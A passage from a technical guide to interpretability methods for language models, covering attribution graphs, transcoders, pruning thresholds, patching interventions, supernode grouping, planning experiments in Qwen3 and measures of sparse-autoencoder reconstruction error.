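| Feature A | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Feature B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Logit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Total | 2.05 | | 1.78 |

The completeness score is 1.78 / 2.05 ≈ 0.87. A program that also averaged in the token and the error node, which have no inputs and so count as fully explained, would get 0.91. Programs may differ on this, so it helps to check which method each one uses before comparing their scores.

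Completeness is higher than replacement here because it measures only each feature's direct inputs. Feature B counts as 80% explained regardless of what happened further upstream. The replacement score is based on whole paths, traced back to their start, so losses at successive steps multiply. In a chain of ten features where each gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

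Path length also helps explain why CLTs tend to have better replacement scores than PLTs. The average path from token to logit in the invented graph is about 2.3 steps long. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues measured an average of 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. A shorter path has fewer places for an error node to enter, so the replacement score can be higher even if each step is no more accurate.

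### What happens to inhibition

Features can also lower an output's logit. In the Michael Jordan graph from Ameisen and colleagues, basketball features have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

Taking absolute values treats positive and negative inputs alike. Suppose the invented graph had another feature, C, which lowers the logit by 2.0, and that B raised it by 4.4 instead of 2.4. The logit would still be 4.0. The absolute values of its inputs would add up to 8.0, so C's share would be 0.25 and B's 0.55. With the signs kept, the shares would be −0.5 and 1.1. Signed shares become very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because the total is close to zero, and this is a good reason to drop the signs.

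The drawback is that influence measures how much a feature is involved in the answer, not whether it supports it. A feature with high influence may have worked against the model's answer, and a replacement score of 0.73 doesn't mean that tokens account for 73% of the logit's value. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. That would remove C from the ranking, which seems worse for someone who wants to know why a model nearly gave a different answer.

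The adjacency matrix keeps the sign of each edge, so an analyst can look it up. But if one feature suppresses another so strongly that the second never activates, the graph normally doesn't show the second feature or the edge to it.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software removes nodes and then edges to make the graph readable.

Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the fewest that together account for a chosen share of the total, usually 80%. The influences in the invented graph add up to 2.05. The token and B account for 65% of this, and adding A brings the share to 87%, so pruning keeps these three and removes the error node.

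To prune edges, the software normalises the remaining graph again and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold. Hanna and colleagues use 0.95 in their example code, and the command-line version defaults to 0.98. At 0.95, the software keeps all six remaining edges in the invented graph, though it only just keeps the last one. At 0.9, it would remove the direct edge from the token to the logit.

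The pruned version of this graph has no error node, although 27% of the influence came from one before pruning. Because pruning can hide how much is unexplained, the scores should come from the unpruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues also score pruned graphs, but they count everything that pruning removed as error. On a prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. At a threshold of 0.7, the graph had 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

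With the default settings, pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and that the values are arbitrary. The links to the two case-study graphs that Hanna and colleagues published on Neuronpedia use node thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, so those graphs show fewer nodes than they would at the default. An analyst who can't find an expected step in a pruned graph should raise the threshold before concluding that the model doesn't take it.

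### Running it

The library installs with `pip install circuit-tracer`. In Python, a graph takes a few lines:

```python
from circuit_tracer import attribute, ReplacementModel
from circuit_tracer.utils import create_graph_files

gemma = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
g = attribute(gemma, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is")
g.to_pt("dallas.pt")

create_graph_files(graph_or_path=g, slug="dallas",
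                   output_path="./graphs/",
                   node_threshold=0.8, edge_threshold=0.95)
```

The name "gemma" is a shortcut for the Gemma Scope PLTs. `attribute` does all the tracing, and `to_pt` saves the full graph, so trying other thresholds later doesn't require tracing again. The last call prunes the graph and writes the files for the viewer, which the library's `serve` function opens in a browser.

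The same steps work as a single command:

```
circuit-tracer attribute --transcoder_set gemma --slug dallas \
  --prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" \
  --graph_file_dir ./graphs --server
```

On Neuronpedia, users open a model's graph page, click "+ New Graph" and type a prompt. The site adds machine-written labels to the features and lets users save and share graphs. Users need the library to trace from the difference between two logits or to work with models the site doesn't cover.

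In the viewer, clicking on a node shows its strongest inputs and outputs and, for a feature, the passages that activate it most. Users can pin the nodes that matter, group similar ones into supernodes, and then test the result by intervention.

### How cost grows with the prompt

Tracing time is roughly the number of active features times the time for one backward pass. Doubling the prompt length roughly doubles both, so tracing takes about four times as long. For the short prompts Hanna and Ameisen used, tracing took seconds on Qwen3 0.6B and a minute or two on the 14B model. The number of output tokens hardly matters, because each adds only one backward pass.

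The library's default limit of 7,500 feature nodes stops this growth. On Gemma 3 1B, PLTs with an L0 of 10 reach the limit at about 29 tokens, and PLTs with an L0 of 100 reach it at the third token. Once the limit applies, the software works back from the output, tracing the most influential features it has found so far and recalculating influence as it goes. It could leave out a feature whose importance becomes clear only after tracing several more steps back, although Hanna and Ameisen consider the omitted features unlikely to matter.

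The limit also reduces memory use. A matrix for 7,500 features has about 56 million entries, or 225 MB at 4 bytes each, whereas 26,000 features would need 2.7 GB. You can raise the limit, but it's usually better to shorten the prompt to the part the behaviour depends on and check that the model still gives the same answer.

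## Reading a graph and testing it by intervention

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so reading one mostly means identifying features with the same role. Ameisen and colleagues find features easiest to label in the early layers, where they tend to respond to particular words, and in the late layers, where they tend to promote particular next words. Features in between are more abstract, and labelling them may require looking at their neighbours in the graph as well as the passages that activate them.

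### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned that the names Dallas and Austin go together. The answer is the same either way, so it isn't possible to tell from the output alone which one the model did.

The graph that Hanna and colleagues published on Neuronpedia has five supernodes, which are groups of features that the analyst treats as one step:

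| Supernode | Active at | Features | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "capital" | 5 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | "state" | 2 | 0, 6 |
| Texas | "Dallas" | 6 | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | "is" | 2 | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities, or say a capital city | "is" | 4 | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The prompt never mentions Texas, yet six Texas features are active at "Dallas". The one in layer 20 is also active at "is", the last word before the answer. We would expect this if the model identified the state and then carried that information forward to "is".

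Grouping features into supernodes takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt about an acronym in which three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The three belong together because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. In general, features in a supernode should promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues also include features with several meanings if one fits the prompt. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. A supernode's label therefore describes what its features have in common on one prompt, and may be wrong for the same features on other prompts.

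Lindsey and colleagues examined a graph for a slightly different prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". They found the path from Dallas through Texas to features that promote "Austin", but also "shortcut" paths that go from Dallas to Austin without passing through a Texas feature. Gemma 2 2B seems to use both kinds of path at once, so it is only partly true that it answers in two steps.

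### Swapping Texas for California

To test the Texas step, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for the same question about Oakland and found a supernode for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4, and set the California features to 10 times their original value. This presumably means their value on the Oakland prompt, since multiplying a silent feature by 10 does nothing. They made the change in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. These were the five most likely next words before and after:

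| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

It is unclear which prompt produced these numbers. The text of the paper gives it as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading over the probabilities gives it as "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The wording may affect the probabilities. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, report a probability of 0.301 for "Austin" with the first wording, although their set-up may differ in other ways.

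The effect is large in any case. Sacramento had a probability of at most 0.036 before the change, so its odds relative to Austin were at most 0.08. Afterwards those odds were about 3.5, more than 40 times as high. The features can clearly control which state's capital the model names, but this doesn't prove that the model normally finds the answer this way.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 makes them suppress what they normally support, and the California features promote a different answer at the same time, so the 0.087 that remains for Austin reflects both effects as well as any contribution from the shortcut. A better test would set the Texas features to zero and leave the California features unchanged. Any remaining support for Austin would then have to come from the shortcut, the error nodes, or Texas features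 that the analyst missed.

### Constrained, iterative and direct-effect patching

Changing a feature affects later features, which affect others in turn. The library by Hanna and colleagues has three ways to handle these downstream effects, and the three can give quite different results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that feature A adds 0.6 to a logit directly and 1.5 to the activation of feature B. B has an activation of 3.0 and adds 2.4 to the logit. An analyst sets A to zero.

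- **Direct-effect patching** keeps every other feature at its original value. B stays at 3.0, so the logit falls by 0.6.
- **Iterative patching**, the library's default, lets later layers respond. B falls to 1.5 and adds only 1.2, so the logit falls by 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8.
- **Constrained patching** holds everything else fixed within a chosen range of layers and lets the later layers respond. The logit falls by 0.6 if the range includes B's layer and by 1.8 if it ends before B.

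If B also had a JumpReLU threshold of 2.0, iterative patching would switch it off completely and the logit would fall by 3.0, which the edges in the graph don't predict.

Iterative patching is the natural choice for testing how an intervention changes the model's output, particularly over several generated words. It is also simple with per-layer transcoders. Hanna and Ameisen multiply the change in a feature's activation by its decoder direction, add the result to the MLP's output, and let the run continue.

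Interventions are harder with cross-layer transcoders because each feature writes to many layers. Adding the feature's direction at every layer during an ordinary run counts some effects twice, because the MLP in layer 6 reacts to the change made in layer 5 and the analyst then adds the transcoder's version of the same reaction. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They change the feature's output at each layer in a range, leave the rest of each MLP's output as it was, and resume the model's computation from the end of the range. They also keep attention patterns fixed, to match the graph.

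Ending the range at the wrong layer can make an important feature look unimportant. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effect of changing the "Analytics" features levelled off before layer 13 and then shrank as they extended the range, because the longer range held fixed the features that should have responded. For each supernode, they picked the range with the largest effect on the logit, which avoids this problem but biases the reported effects somewhat upward.

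Direct-effect patching can check whether a feature acts through other features. If most of its effect disappears when the other features are held fixed, the feature acts through them.

### Separating the language from the answer

The Dallas intervention replaced one supernode with another. The prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" allows a different test, in which one part of the answer should change while another stays the same. Hanna and colleagues traced this prompt with the Gemma Scope PLTs and found separate features for basketball and Spanish. The Spanish supernode has 13 features at the last word, all in layers 17 to 25, the last third of the model.

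If language and topic are separate, suppressing the Spanish features should change the language but keep the topic. Hanna and colleagues saw roughly this when they steered those features to negative values at every position after the start marker. The continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". This is only one sampled continuation, though, and it is factually wrong, since Jordan never played for Boston.

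Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on the English version of the prompt in their 18-layer model. The graph had one path from "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing either supernode greatly reduced the "basketball" logit but affected the other supernode much less, as expected if the two paths are parallel.

### From one run to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine many graphs into one account of a task. Analysts therefore have to build the general claim themselves, using many prompts, matched controls and predictions written down before the test.

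In the Dallas example, the general claim might be that Gemma 2 2B finds a city's state capital by first identifying the state. If so, swapping one state's features for another's should change the answer to the other state's capital for most pairs of states. The same swap should also change answers to other questions about the state. With California's features in place of Texas's, "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is" should produce "Los Angeles". If it produces "Sacramento", the features probably promote that word and don't represent the state.

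Controls are necessary because multiplying any set of features by 10 may disrupt a model. The control should change the same number of features in the same layers, chosen without regard to their labels.

Stating the prediction first matters because almost any result can look meaningful afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

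### Planning in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen took the step from one prompt to many in their study of planning, published in April 2026. They say that a model plans only if one of its internal representations meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to produce a specific word or idea later on.
2. **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to write the words in between so that the planned word fits.

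The second condition excludes many cases. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already have an Austin feature active at "Texas", and that feature might cause it to output "Austin" two words later. But the model would output "is" with or without that feature, so this isn't backward planning.

Reading a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to meet the first condition either. Hanna and Ameisen trained simple classifiers to predict which animal Llama 3 8B would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and the classifiers did fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

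For the main tests, they used sentences in which a small word has to agree with a word that comes after it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is about to say "accountant" should write "an". There were 458 descriptions of this kind, of which 105 needed "an". Another 360 prompts were about counting, such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the next word should be "is" only if one animal is left. Hanna and Ameisen traced five sizes of Qwen3:

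| Size | Says "an" when needed | Says "is" when needed | Features for the planned word, when "an" is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, 1.7B | Never | Fails | Seldom active |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance | Far fewer when the model fails |
| 8B | Sometimes | Always | Far fewer when the model fails |
| 14B | Over 80% of the time | Always | Many, whether it succeeds or fails |

The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them the wrong verb, the models still produced the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". But they could not use the number earlier, to choose the verb.

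Hanna and Ameisen picked planning features by a rule rather than by eye. A feature counted if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least 5 of the 10 passages that activated it most. They set these features to zero where the model had succeeded and multiplied them by 5 where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on prompts that needed "a", perhaps because models write "a" unless something makes them write "an". Boosting the same number of randomly chosen active features didn't help.

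The planning features work largely through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen used direct-effect patching to test a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, without planning, because its direction happens to resemble the one for "an". The effects became much weaker, and boosting now hurt as often as it helped.

A Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", was much less successful. No model produced "la" more than 60% of the time when it was needed, few planning features were active, and changing them had little effect. This may be because Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish, but the result still doesn't extend to every kind of agreement.

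Rhyming couplets require planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14B model completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. They then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. They found no evidence that the models also planned backwards, which would have made the second line written under the new rhyme lead up to it better than the original second line did. Given either line without its last word, and still steered towards the new rhyme, the models produced that rhyme about equally often.

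So planning improved with model size, but only over short distances. The 14B model sometimes had a feature for a specific rhyme word a few words before the word itself, for example before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase that fitted the word. The effect depended heavily on steering strength, and most couplets had no such features.

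### Clause boundaries in Llama 3.2 1B

Much smaller models also have mechanisms that carry over from one sentence to another. Lindsey and colleagues describe work by Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller on fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which can be read in two ways. "The file" can be the object of "changed", as when the sentence continues ", he was arrested", or the subject of the main clause, as when it continues "was discarded".

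The transcoder graphs for Llama 3.2 1B include features for "this token ends a clause" and "this token is a sentence's subject". Changing the clause features changes how the model continues an ambiguous fragment. This is a good test because the fragment's two readings lead to different continuations, so an analyst can say in advance which should become more likely. A change that merely disrupted the model's processing would be less likely to produce a grammatical sentence with the other reading.

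### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Generalising is much harder if the features all come from one prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a useful case because researchers already knew roughly how the model does the task. GPT-2 small can continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found individual MLP neurons that suppress years below the starting year and promote years above it, whatever the starting year is.

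Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 features per layer and made a graph for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, the team took the 16 features with the strongest edges to that token. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible ending.

Some features looked right on the original prompt but turned out to do something else:

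| Feature | Active for starting years | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Endings above about 12, mostly above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Endings from about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Endings near 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low endings, often the wrong ones |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even endings |

Feature 425104 had the strongest edge to "18". It appears to promote large numbers in general, which gives the right answer on most prompts because most starting years are smaller. The passages that activate it most suggest that it compares years, because it fires before the later dates in a series, but it promotes 62 even if the war began in 1790.

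Feature 399423 also fires on words like "and" in "pros and cons", and Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in general. A few top passages seem like weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the passages did not match the calculated effects for several other features.

The features are narrow partly because of how Goodfire chose them. A search that starts from the year 1711 will find features that respond to 11, and there may be similar ones for other years. Goodfire acknowledges that combining results from many prompts might remove irrelevant features and produce something closer to the known mechanism. Goodfire also calculated each feature's contribution to the output without ablating any features, so the analysis doesn't show how much worse the model would perform without them.

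### Lookup tables and lost geometry

Narrow features like these could also come from the transcoder itself. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model, and their main example is addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence that language models represent numbers on something like a helix and add them using trigonometry. Graphs of addition instead show what look like entries in a lookup table, such as a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

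In a helix, a number $n$ has a position along a line and an angle around it. With a period of 10, for example, its coordinates could be

$$\left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

Numbers with the same last digit then have the same angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. One rule, $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, covers every pair of numbers, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each combination of last digits.

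Training gives a transcoder no reason to keep this structure. If ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, a dictionary with one feature per digit can reconstruct each point perfectly with a single active feature, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Nothing in a graph of these separate features shows that 3 lies between 2 and 4. The feature directions still hold some of this information, since those for neighbouring digits have a cosine similarity of cos 36° ≈ 0.81, but an analyst would have to compare directions across many prompts to notice the circle.

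Ameisen and colleagues give a reason to expect some kind of intermediate step in any case. With attention fixed, the input to a feature at the equals sign is one amount from the first number plus another from the second, plus a constant. Call this input $h(x, y)$. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same parts. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes both terms on the left positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where it would be wrong. No single step can go from the separate numbers to a feature for their sum. The same argument applies to the model's own neurons, so the lookup features may be standing in for a real step, even if they misrepresent its form.

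The same uncertainty arises with rhymes. To rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for "-ent". Lindsey and colleagues can't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or whether the transcoder has split one good rule into several features. Narrow features therefore don't by themselves show that the model uses narrow rules.

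### Automating supernodes with probe prompts

An experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph, according to an estimate that Birardi and Paulo cite, so it is hard to study dozens of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their directions and connections, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed.

Birardi and Paulo instead group features by how they behave on a few related prompts. A language model writes four or five variations of the original prompt, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software records where each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to assign it a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is labeled "Texas", and one that peaks on small words just before "Austin" is labeled "Say (Austin)". Other roles cover features that respond to a family of related words and features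 that are active across much of the prompt. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The variations help because one prompt can be misleading. Feature 74108 in layer 20 peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it might seem to detect that word. On the other prompts it also peaks on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so it gets the label "Say (capital)".

For Dallas, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The published human version has 21 features and scores 0.70 for completeness and 0.30 for replacement. The automatic version scores higher mostly because it includes far more features.

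A fairer way to compare the groups is to change their features and see whether the model's answer changes as intended. Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing the original state's features and boosting those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. Automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and human groups for 38. Random sets with the same number of features in the same layers succeeded for none, and a control that chose features by their influence in the graph, ignoring labels, succeeded for at most 6. The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to matter, and the human groups covered only the Dallas side, since nobody had labelled the other states by hand.

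They also tried swaps between every pair of items in four sets of questions:

| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state that contains a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

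The labels clearly carry useful information, but these percentages are best cases. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes, searched for a strength that worked, and counted a success if any combination did. Changing all three groups together (city, state and capital) was the winning combination for only 15% of state pairs. For the random features, they took the best of three random sets per pair, with a similar search over strengths. This difference in attempts is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 72.8% against 0.7%, but an analyst who fixed one setting in advance would succeed less often than the percentages for the labelled groups suggest. Most of the successful strengths were near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the starting value of 20.

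In three of the four sets, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Suppressing the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct, because almost any large disturbance can do it. Changing the answer to a specific alternative is stronger evidence, because that is much less likely to happen by accident.

The method has worked on one model and one kind of question, in which the answer requires two facts. Birardi and Paulo set the rules by hand and didn't test how sensitive the results are to them. But the method takes only 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a modest graphics processor, so it is practical to check a claim on many prompts and correct by hand any groups that look wrong.

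### What to write down

Small omissions can make an analysis impossible to repeat. The Dallas paper leaves both its prompt and its dictionary uncertain. Hanna and colleagues say they used the 2.5M CLT, which has about 98,000 features per layer, but every feature number in the linked graph is below 16,384. The graph probably comes from a narrower dictionary, and anyone who looked up its numbers in the larger one would find unrelated features. Birardi and Paulo name Gemma 2 2B in their abstract but its chat version in their limitations.

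Another person needs the following:

- **Model and software.** The exact model, including whether it is the base or chat version, the dictionary's full name and revision, the library version and the numerical precision.
- **Prompt.** The complete text, with any start marker, chat formatting and words written on the model's behalf, along with the most likely next tokens and their probabilities.
- **Graph.** The output traced, the limit on feature nodes, the pruning thresholds, and the scores before pruning. The saved graph file is better still.
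- **Supernodes.** The layer, token position and number of every feature, with its label and the reason for including it. The library's viewer stores the groups in the page's web address, so saving the link preserves them.
- **Intervention.** The patching mode, layers, token positions and multipliers, whether attention could change, and which prompt supplied the "original" activations.
- **Prediction.** What should change and what should stay the same, with a date before the test.
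- **Controls.** How many random sets there were, how the analyst chose them, and the random seeds.
- **Everything else tried.** Prompts that the analyst dropped, strengths and layer ranges that didn't work, and features that didn't fit the story.

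## Measuring how much of the computation is left out

An intervention can only test features that the dictionary contains. If the dictionary never learned a feature for some step of the computation, that step won't appear in any graph, and ablations won't reveal that it's missing. Analysts therefore need to measure separately how much of the computation their tools leave out.

### Reconstruction error in SAEs

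The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares an SAE's squared error with how much the activations vary around their average $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus the explained variance. The fully trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B explains 85% of the variance, so its FVU is 0.15. The value depends on which tokens are included in the average. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) leaves out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct tokens near the start more easily.

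FVU treats all directions alike, although the model may ignore some and depend heavily on others. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure how much its prediction loss rises. Many report the result as the share of loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

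This percentage can be misleading, as some invented numbers show:

| Site | Original loss | Loss with zeros | Loss with reconstruction | Rise | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2.50 | 12.00 | 2.70 | 0.20 | 98% |
| One MLP's output | 2.50 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 0.02 | 80% |

The residual-stream SAE has the better percentage but raises the loss ten times as much. Zeroing the residual stream destroys everything the model has computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The rise in loss is easier to interpret, since a rise of 0.20 means the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability.

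How large a rise in loss should cause concern is less clear, and Engels and colleagues describe a disagreement about it. Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random errors of the same length. Two later studies found that this difference disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. The later comparison seems fairer, because real activations presumably differ mostly in directions that the model uses. By that standard, SAE errors are no more harmful than random ones, though they still raise the loss.

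### Dark matter

Engels and colleagues call the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained "dark matter". Earlier work had found that this error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, even though a larger dictionary has room for rarer features.

To study what SAEs leave out, Engels and colleagues recorded about 247,000 activations and fitted the linear map that best predicts an SAE's error from the activation $\mathbf{x}$ it reconstructs. They did this for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If an SAE has no feature for the direction of a unit vector $\mathbf{u}$, its error contains roughly $(\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$. The map can predict this part because it is linear in $\mathbf{x}$, but it cannot predict errors that depend on $\mathbf{x}$ in a more complicated way.

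The map explained about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The error's squared length was even more predictable, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of its variance.

As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank. The unpredictable part, which the paper calls nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. So the features that larger dictionaries add seem to come from the predictable part. The fitted curves also suggest that some predictable error would remain even in a very wide dictionary. Raising the L0 reduces nonlinear error but leaves more features to read on each token.

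Each part of the SAE's error, including the nonlinear part, raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part had a higher reconstruction error and less interpretable features. The model evidently uses something in the nonlinear error that a sparse list of directions describes badly.

Keeping the SAE's decoder but optimising the feature activations for each input reduced nonlinear error only slightly, so the encoder's choice of features is probably not the main cause. Predicting part of the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more.

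Small and large SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens badly. If a 16k dictionary does unusually badly on a particular kind of text, a 256k one probably will too, so someone interested in that text can check it with the smaller dictionary first.

These experiments cover SAEs only, but they may help explain the disagreement over skip transcoders. A skip connection is a linear map from the input, so it can account for predictable error without adding any interpretable features. This would improve reconstruction but add little to the graph.

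### How much of a graph starts at error nodes

The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer model has 10 million features, an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, still has an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

In a graph, these errors become error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report scores for two graphs of the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which their model completes with "telephone". The graph built with CLTs had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph built with PLTs had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

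Path length could account for nearly all of this difference. Suppose each step keeps a share of influence equal to the completeness score. Paths for the capital-cities prompt average 2.3 steps for CLTs and 3.7 for PLTs, so the remaining shares of influence would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. The close match is partly luck, because the two prompts differ.

Scores on open models vary widely:

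| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT, one prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, PLTs, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs by Draye and colleagues | – | about 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Dallas, 458 automatically grouped features | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Dallas, 21 features grouped by hand | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The last two rows, from Birardi and Paulo, give scores for a selection of features, so the scores depend on the analyst's choices as well as the dictionary. The prompts and models also differ, so the 0.8 doesn't show that those CLTs are better than the one on the 18-layer model.

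A circuit that looks simple can still need its error nodes. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error terms severely disrupted Pythia-70M, so much of their small circuits' performance came from vectors that nobody could interpret.

Averages also hide the prompts on which a dictionary fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and mixed capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. The dictionary had seen little text like this in training. Auditors often care most about unusual prompts, so they need a score for each prompt they study.

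Even a high score means only that features account for the influence. A feature with a wrong label or no label counts as much as one the analyst understands.

### Agreement on the next token

A stricter test is to run the replacement model without error nodes and check whether it predicts the same next token as the original. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and the predictions matched on 50% of prompts. The replacement model recomputed its attention patterns, so an error in one layer could change where later heads attended. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases.

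*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% agreement for Qwen3 0.6B, or 148 of 150 prompts. It traces three operations, with 50 prompts for each, in systems that store facts about a user between conversations. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add, update, delete or keep them, and Read answers questions from the store.

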